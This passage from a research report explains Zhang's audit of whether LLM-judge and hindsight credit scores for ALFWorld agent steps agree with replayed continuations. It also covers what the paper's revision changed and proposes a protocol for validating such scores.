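### What the scores agreed with

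The main comparison uses Zhang's older data, which has only three continuations per action but covers 1,768 steps. Zhang calculated the Spearman correlation between score and measured effect within each run and took the median over runs.

The judge's median was 0.114 over 32 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.168. When Zhang shuffled the judge's grades among the steps of each run 10,000 times, the median was rarely as high (p = 0.002). The hindsight score's median was 0.019 over 37 runs, with an interval of −0.109 to 0.081, and shuffled scores often gave a median at least as high (p = 0.31). The hindsight score may still be weakly related to the measured effects. The results also don't prove that the judge is better, because Zhang did not test the difference between the two.

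The judge's measured correlation is small, but noise in the replay probably lowers it. In Zhang's simulation of this design, a score with a true correlation of about 0.25 had a measured correlation of about half that, close to the judge's. Zhang warns against using the simulation to infer the judge's true accuracy, because real data may differ from simulated data.

The correlation may also come from differences between action types. If examining objects rarely affects the outcome and the judge usually marks it as redundant, the grades will correlate with the effects even if the judge cannot tell which examinations matter. Shuffling grades only among actions of the same type would test this.

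The newer data, with 16 continuations per action, did not settle the question. The judge's median correlation was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775, but the correlation was defined for only 13 of 43 runs. With four steps per run and three possible grades, the correlation is 0.775 when the judge marks down only one step and that step has the lowest measured effect. A judge that marked down one step at random would pick the lowest a quarter of the time. The hindsight score's median correlation was 0.200 over 23 runs, with an interval from −0.316 to 0.600.

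The hindsight score closely followed the model's ordinary probability of the action, as the two-action example suggested it would. The median correlation between them was 0.88, while that probability had almost no correlation with the measured effects (−0.03). In one run, the agent picked up the same cloth from the same place four times. The model gave the last two of these actions a probability close to 1, and both scored 1.142, near the maximum. Their measured effects were −0.17 and +0.25, but these came from so few continuations that one more success for the original action would have raised the measured effect by 0.33.

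Zhang also calculated how much the outcome changed the action's log-probability, which is closer to the ratio in Bayes' rule. This change also had no detectable correlation with the measured effects, so the shortcut in the formula is not the only problem. The model may be poor at inferring which actions led to a given ending, or the mixture of successes and failures may have obscured a real relation.

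A score can fail this check and still be useful for training. Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO reached a 91.4% success rate in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO using the same Qwen model. Zhang explains why this is possible. Adding 0.5 to the score of every action the agent might take at step 3 leaves the average training update unchanged but moves step 3 up the ranking of the run's steps. HCAPO also adds its score to the usual GRPO score, so much of the training signal remains even if the hindsight part is noise.

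Zhang trained the agent under seven credit rules to test whether scores that agree better with replay also train the agent better, but the results were inconclusive. No rule reliably beat the untrained agent's 42.2%, and the experiment could not have detected differences smaller than about 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison. The rules also led to different amounts of training, from 8 to 112 updates per round, because steps with zero credit dropped out of the data.

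### What changed in the revision

An earlier version of the paper reports the same correlations, 0.114 and 0.019, but draws different conclusions from them. It concludes that no score did better than its own shuffled control, and that the hindsight score's true agreement with replay was close to zero. The first conclusion relied on a rule that counted a score as no better than chance if its interval overlapped the interval for one set of shuffled scores. But two numbers can differ even when their intervals overlap, and a single shuffle is noisy. The second conclusion relied on the correction that Zhang later withdrew.

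The earlier version also reports that 30.5% of steps were "pivotal", meaning that their measured effect was not zero. The revision shows that this figure is mostly arithmetic. With three continuations for each of five actions, the effect is

(successes of the original)/3 − (successes of the alternatives)/12.

A step's measured effect is zero only if the alternatives together have exactly four times as many successes as the original, so the total has to be a multiple of five. One lucky success in 15 continuations is therefore enough to make a step "pivotal". Zhang calculated that 537 steps would have a nonzero effect if each step's successes were distributed at random among the five actions, compared with the 540 that actually did.

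The revised paper does not support the claim that replay showed judges to be worthless, or the claim that it showed about a third of steps to be decisive. Readers who know only the earlier version may believe both.

### Choosing where to repair a failed run

Correlations over all steps weight every step equally, including the many that hardly matter. Zhang also tested whether the scores help in deciding where to change a failed run, using the 30 failures among the 43 runs.

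1. Each score picks one of the run's four positions, the one with the lowest score.
2. At that position, the alternative with the most successes in the first set replaces the original action.
3. The second set supplies the success rates of the replacement and of the original action.

Measuring with a separate set avoids the selection bias described earlier. One further rule selected the step where the agent was least confident, and another selected a step at random.

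| Position chosen by | Success with the replacement | Success with the original action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hindsight score | 10.21% | 1.67% | 8.54 points |
| Lowest confidence | 10.21% | 1.67% | 8.54 points |
| Lowest judge score | 10.42% | 5.42% | 5.00 points |
| Random choice | 6.88% | 3.75% | 3.13 points |
| Average over all four positions | 7.86% | 4.11% | 3.75 points |

The hindsight score's gain of 8.54 points has an interval of 0.6 to 20.6, adjusted for the seven comparisons Zhang made. This supports the claim that going back to the chosen step and taking the replacement action works better than repeating the original action there. It doesn't show that the score is good for choosing the step, because a replacement that has already done well in 16 trials should help at many steps.

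To tell whether the score helped, we have to compare the position selected using it with a random position under the same replacement rule. The replacement succeeded 10.21% of the time at the selected position and 6.88% at the random one. The difference is 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the score may have helped a good deal or not at all.

The last row of the table breaks down the 8.54-point gain. Replacing the action at an average position gains 3.75 points. Replacing it at the position chosen by the score leads to a success rate 2.34 points higher than replacing it at an average position. The remaining 2.45 points arose because the original action did unusually badly at the chosen position, which makes the gain larger without making more runs succeed.

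The hindsight and confidence rules chose the same position in 23 of the 30 runs, so their equal results are not independent evidence. Removing the outcome from the model's prompt changed 7 of the 30 positions but left the average success rate the same. In 27 runs, two or more steps tied for the judge's lowest grade, and Zhang broke ties by choosing the earliest step, so the judge's result may depend as much on that rule as on the grades.

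With 30 runs, the test was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Zhang estimates that if the hindsight score's position were 5 points better than a random one, the test would have found a clear difference only about 45% of the time, compared with about 91% with 80 runs.

Zhang later ran new continuations on the same failures and let the hindsight score choose from all 36 to 50 eligible steps in each run. A score that finds good places should do better with more to choose from. The new continuations succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% when the score chose from only the original four positions. Zhang gives no interval for this difference, and chance could explain it, but the result doesn't support the score. The advantage of choosing an alternative by its replay count, rather than taking the first one listed, also fell from 7.5 points in the original data to 0.8 points in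 the new data, where the interval included zero.

### How far these results reach

All of this evidence comes from one game with pass/fail outcomes, and most of it from one small model that usually failed. When most continuations fail whatever the agent does, most measured effects must be close to zero, and their ranking will be unstable. A stronger agent might have more steps with large effects, which would make repeated replays agree more closely. But its success rates might also be closer to one half, where each estimate is noisiest, so we can't predict whether agreement would rise or fall. When Zhang repeated the hindsight test with Llama-3.1-8B, the median correlation was −0.043, no different from shuffled scores, but this was another small model in the same game.

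The audited steps were also not a random sample. Zhang had to leave out the 13% of steps with Qwen and 27% with Llama where the agent failed to offer four distinct alternatives. With Qwen, the excluded steps tended to be those where the model was most certain, so the audit provides little evidence about confident mistakes.

The results also don't rule out that a better judge would do well. Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and newer models repaired many of the failed runs in ReplayRCA. Good replacements could account for most of that success, but one model scored lower when it had to repair the last step, which suggests that its choice of which step to repair mattered too.

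Other checks of this kind are rare. C3's scores for messages between agents agreed with fresh continuations almost as well as repeated replays agreed with each other, but *The Trace Is the State* obtains those scores by executing alternatives, so using them does not avoid the extra runs. Zhang discusses another check, from CARL, a training method tested on agents that answer questions through several searches. CARL's developers used resampled continuations to identify critical states, and found that the agent tended to be less certain there. If we pick a critical and a non-critical state at random, the reported effect size means that the agent is less certain in the critical one about 71% of the time. In Zhang's game, the 13.1% of steps where the agent was least confident contained 11.9% of the steps with a nonzero effect, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence against CARL's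 finding, because the effect labels in Zhang's game largely depend on whether any continuation happened to succeed.

### A protocol for checking a score

Another Zhang argues in the credit-assignment survey that judges and learned critics remain proxies until someone calibrates them against interventions or continuations. The ALFWorld audit suggests how to do this.

1. Fix the scores, the steps to test and the alternatives before running any continuations. Choose the steps without looking at their scores, and include some at which the agent was nearly certain.
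2. Match the comparison to what the score is supposed to measure. The ratio in Bayes' rule compares an action with a redraw, so the plain mean of four other actions is the wrong standard for it. The ratio also ranks a rise from 2% to 4% above a rise from 50% to 70%, whereas a difference in success rates ranks them the other way round.
3. Run two independent sets of fresh continuations for every action, including the original. If the score itself came from continuations, do not reuse them.
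4. Report how well the two sets agree, in size and in order, before reporting anything about the score. This sets the ceiling. If the sets barely agree, add continuations or stop, because a low correlation for the score will mean nothing.
5. Report how many values were tied and how many correlations were undefined. Leave undefined cases undefined, since filling them with zeros would make the score look worse than the data can show.
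6. Shuffle the score many times among the tested steps of the same run, and again among steps of the same type and stage. Resample whole runs to calculate the intervals.
7. If people will use the score to choose steps, test the choice. Select the replacement with one set and measure it with the other, then compare it both with rerunning the original action and with the same replacement rule at a random position. Averaging over all the candidate positions is better than drawing one, because it removes the luck of the draw at no extra cost once the continuations exist.
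8. State the smallest advantage that the test could reliably have detected.
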